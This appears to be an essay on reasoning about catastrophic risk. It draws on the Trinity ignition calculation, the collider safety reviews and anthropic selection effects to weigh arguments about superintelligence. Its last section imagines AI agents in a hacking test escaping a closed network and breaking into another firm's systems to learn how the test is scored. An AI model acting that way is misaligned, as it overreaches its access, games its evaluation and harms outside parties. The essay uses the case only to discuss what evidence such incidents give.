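Physicists have run tests that some of them feared might kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested to colleagues on the American atomic bomb project that an explosion's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough heat to set off more fusion, the whole atmosphere would burn. Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, took it seriously. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton years later, wrote that he would have stopped the work if the odds of such a disaster had exceeded about three in a million.

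A fire of this kind spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the worst case, in which nuclei react whenever they touch and all the energy released stays in the air. Even so, the hot air lost energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it at every temperature they considered. The margin narrowed at the highest temperatures, but heating a large enough ball of air that far, nearly 60 metres in radius, would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. The bomb tested at Trinity, in New Mexico, in July 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

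According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew before Trinity that ignition was impossible, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the bomb would wipe out all life. The written calculation was more cautious. It gave no probability and ended by calling for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take seawater with about twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

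The wartime physicists relied on theory before a test that they could not repeat if they were wrong, as in the situation Yudkowsky describes. But their theory rested on well-tested premises, such as the electrical repulsion between nuclei and the rate at which hot electrons radiate. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting the goals that AI training produces.

A calculation can start from good premises and still be incomplete. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the reactions of lithium-7. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The ignition calculation could have failed in the same way, by omitting a reaction that nobody had thought of.

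### Colliders and cosmic rays

Similar fears arose in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began smashing gold nuclei together at Brookhaven, near New York. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* covers three possibilities:

- A collision might create a small black hole that swallows the Earth.
- It might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
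- It might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks and might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

The reviewers found no reason to delay the machine. CERN commissioned a similar study before it started the LHC.

The best argument in these studies uses a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, mostly protons from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed, and some carry far more energy than a collider can give a proton. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10^17 eV to match an LHC collision, because it strikes a target at rest. About 5 × 10^-14 such particles hit each square centimetre every second. Multiplying by the Earth's area and age gives

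5 × 10^-14 × 5 × 10^18 cm² × 1.4 × 10^17 s ≈ 3.5 × 10^22

collisions. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, compared this with the 10^17 collisions they expected in each large LHC detector. They concluded that nature had already run the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. Two protons that meet head-on in a collider can leave a new object almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray would send it through the Earth at high speed. A dangerous object made by a cosmic ray might therefore escape, while one made in the collider near Geneva might stay in the Earth. Ellis and colleagues responded by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, electrically neutral black hole. If cosmic rays made black holes that grow quickly,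 these stars would not have lasted as long as astronomers observe. A black hole that grew too slowly to destroy them would take billions of years to harm the Earth.

RHIC itself also provided data relevant to the strangelet risk. Its collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet in such heat would be like an ice cube in a furnace, and the LHC's collisions would be at least as hot.

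The safety case for the LHC did not depend entirely on theories that only the LHC could test, because cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years. No natural process has been producing superintelligent agents, so there is no comparable record of planets surviving them.

### When the safety calculation may be wrong

A calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

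P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X given A). Suppose it puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if there is one. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

which is a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so improving the reported figure hardly helps. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the LHC safety review, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster. Putting 10^-40 into the formula in place of one in a billion still gives one in a million.

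Ord and colleagues do not think a one in a thousand chance of error is pessimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One RHIC safety argument took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 × 10^-9 per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

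The remaining number, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is mostly guesswork. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to put it below 0.15% without a substantive argument. That seems too strict, because most errors would not matter. An error in the calculated growth rate of black holes, for instance, would not affect the separate theoretical reasons for expecting them to decay at once. Ord and colleagues also praise safety cases that combine several arguments. If three independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. In practice the arguments are never fully independent, and if there is a one in 100,000 chance of a mistake that would make all three fail, the combined chance of failure cannot be lower than that.

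They admit that their own argument may be wrong too. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million makes the overall probability about one in ten million.

Their point also applies to alarming estimates. If an argument implies a 99% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, but has an even chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 10%, the overall risk is about 55%. Doubts about the argument therefore weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty much more than they weaken the case for caution.

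### Believing a theory and acting on it

A person can take precautions against something that she thinks will probably not happen. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a disaster that costs L, and the disaster has probability p, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means

p > C / L

If the disaster would be a thousand times as bad as the precaution, the precaution is justified once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%. By this rule, someone who gives Yudkowsky's theory a 2% chance of being true should support the precaution, even though she should not accept the theory.

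This simple version assumes the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only a fraction r, the threshold rises to C / (r × L), which is 1% for a precaution that prevents a tenth of such disasters. The cost C should also include lost benefits, such as medicines that a delayed AI system would have found, and any new danger the precaution creates. For example, a pause by careful developers might leave careless ones in the lead.

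The obvious objection is that the rule justifies heeding any theory that is alarming enough. Philosophers call an extreme case "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will kill a trillion people by magic. However improbable this is, he can always name a larger number and push the threshold below it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. This answers the charge of mugging, but the claimed probabilities may still be poorly supported. A larger L is a reason to check p more carefully, but it doesn't make p any higher.

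Ord and colleagues give a better reason why the rule does not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, or describe how it would, but holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do it, so the two imaginary risks cancel. An alarming theory needs a reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other, and the strength of that reason depends on the quality of the evidence. Chemistry provides such a reason for keeping petrol away from a flame. The reason to worry about AI is weaker, because the behaviour of trained systems is still hard to predict, but it is much stronger than the mugger's.

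A second check is to consider alarming theories together. Suppose someone generously gives each of 500 unrelated predictions of doom for the coming decade a probability of 0.2%, on the grounds that one can never be sure. The chance that at least one comes true is then

1 - 0.998^500 ≈ 63%

which hardly anybody believes. So most of these theories must deserve much less than 0.2%, and only evidence can show which ones deserve more. Acting on all 500 would also use up money and attention needed for the few real dangers.

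Better evidence also helps people choose the precaution. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had advised against launching in the cold. *Big Bang, Low Bar* uses the case to argue that people often have to act on rough, contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is right, but Boisjoly had evidence as well as a theory. Rubber seals in the boosters had been damaged on earlier flights, and some of the worst damage had occurred on a cold day. This evidence pointed to a specific precaution, waiting for warmer weather.

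### What survivors can learn from the past

Earlier shuttles had returned safely despite damage to their seals, and NASA's managers took this as a sign that the seals were good enough. The same mistake is even easier to make about disasters that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to look back on one.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the bias with a single possible catastrophe in our past, such as an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose it had a probability P of happening and, if it did happen, a probability Q of preventing humans from existing now. Among worlds that do contain humans today, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is

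P × (1 - Q) / (1 - P × Q)

The table shows the result when P is 50%.

| Chance that the catastrophe would have prevented us (Q) | Share of surviving worlds with one in their past |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Observers who took the last figure at face value would think such catastrophes are fifty times rarer than they are, and the record is least reliable for the worst disasters.

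Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, noticed that the cosmic-ray argument has this weakness wherever it relies on the Earth's survival, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet that a strangelet had destroyed. They relied instead on the survival of objects whose destruction we would have survived, including the other planets and very old stars. Vacuum decay, the fatal change in empty space, needed a different argument because we could not see it coming. If it were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. They concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years and put the risk from colliders below 10^-12 per year.

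Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the risk of most catastrophes, because an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not it contained planets, and which is the case where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument. Kent's criticism of their final step is stronger. They assumed that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as colliders do, but on sufficiently conservative assumptions the factor is only ten. That raises the limit on the risk from colliders to 10^-10 per year, an expected loss of almost one life a year in a population of eight billion, before counting future generations.

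The LHC has run for years without harm, and philosophers disagree about how much this adds to the evidence that it is safe. Some say it adds nothing, since nobody would have survived to observe a catastrophe. John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests otherwise. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen has good reason to think that they meant to miss, although he could not have observed his own death. If Leslie is right, safe experience with increasingly capable AI is also evidence of safety, but only for systems like those already run.

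Selection effects do not hide smaller failures. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a theory of large disasters against the frequency of small ones when the theory predicts both. Nobody has yet worked out such a prediction for AI, so people could interpret the same small failure in opposite ways.

### What a survivable failure would show

Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of AI agents inside a closed network. The agents get out and break into another firm's computers to try to learn how the test is scored. That firm notices, the company traces the attack to its own agents, and nobody is hurt.

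Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument could read this as an early, mild case of what he fears. The agents had a narrow task and went after information and access they hadn't been given, because it might help. The company's barriers failed. If a much more capable system got out in the same way, people might have no chance to respond.

Someone who agrees with Christiano could read the attack as the kind of survivable test he predicted. People noticed and traced it, so they could repair the weakness and study what the agents had done. The agents were taking a hacking test, so their willingness to hack would be less surprising than a chatbot's. Agents that want to know how a test is scored also don't necessarily want power or survival for its own sake.

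Both readings would fit the facts, so such an incident could do little to decide between them. It would count against the expectation that the agents would stay within the limits of the test. It would also give some support to instrumental convergence, since the agents sought access that would help with their task. But that support would be weak unless someone had predicted how often this would happen if the theory were true.

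If trial and error works, escapes should become rarer as developers repair each weakness, even while the models improve, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, each repair may hold only until a model is capable enough to get around it. Researchers cannot tell from a single incident which of these is happening. They would need developers to report every escape and how many agents they had run.
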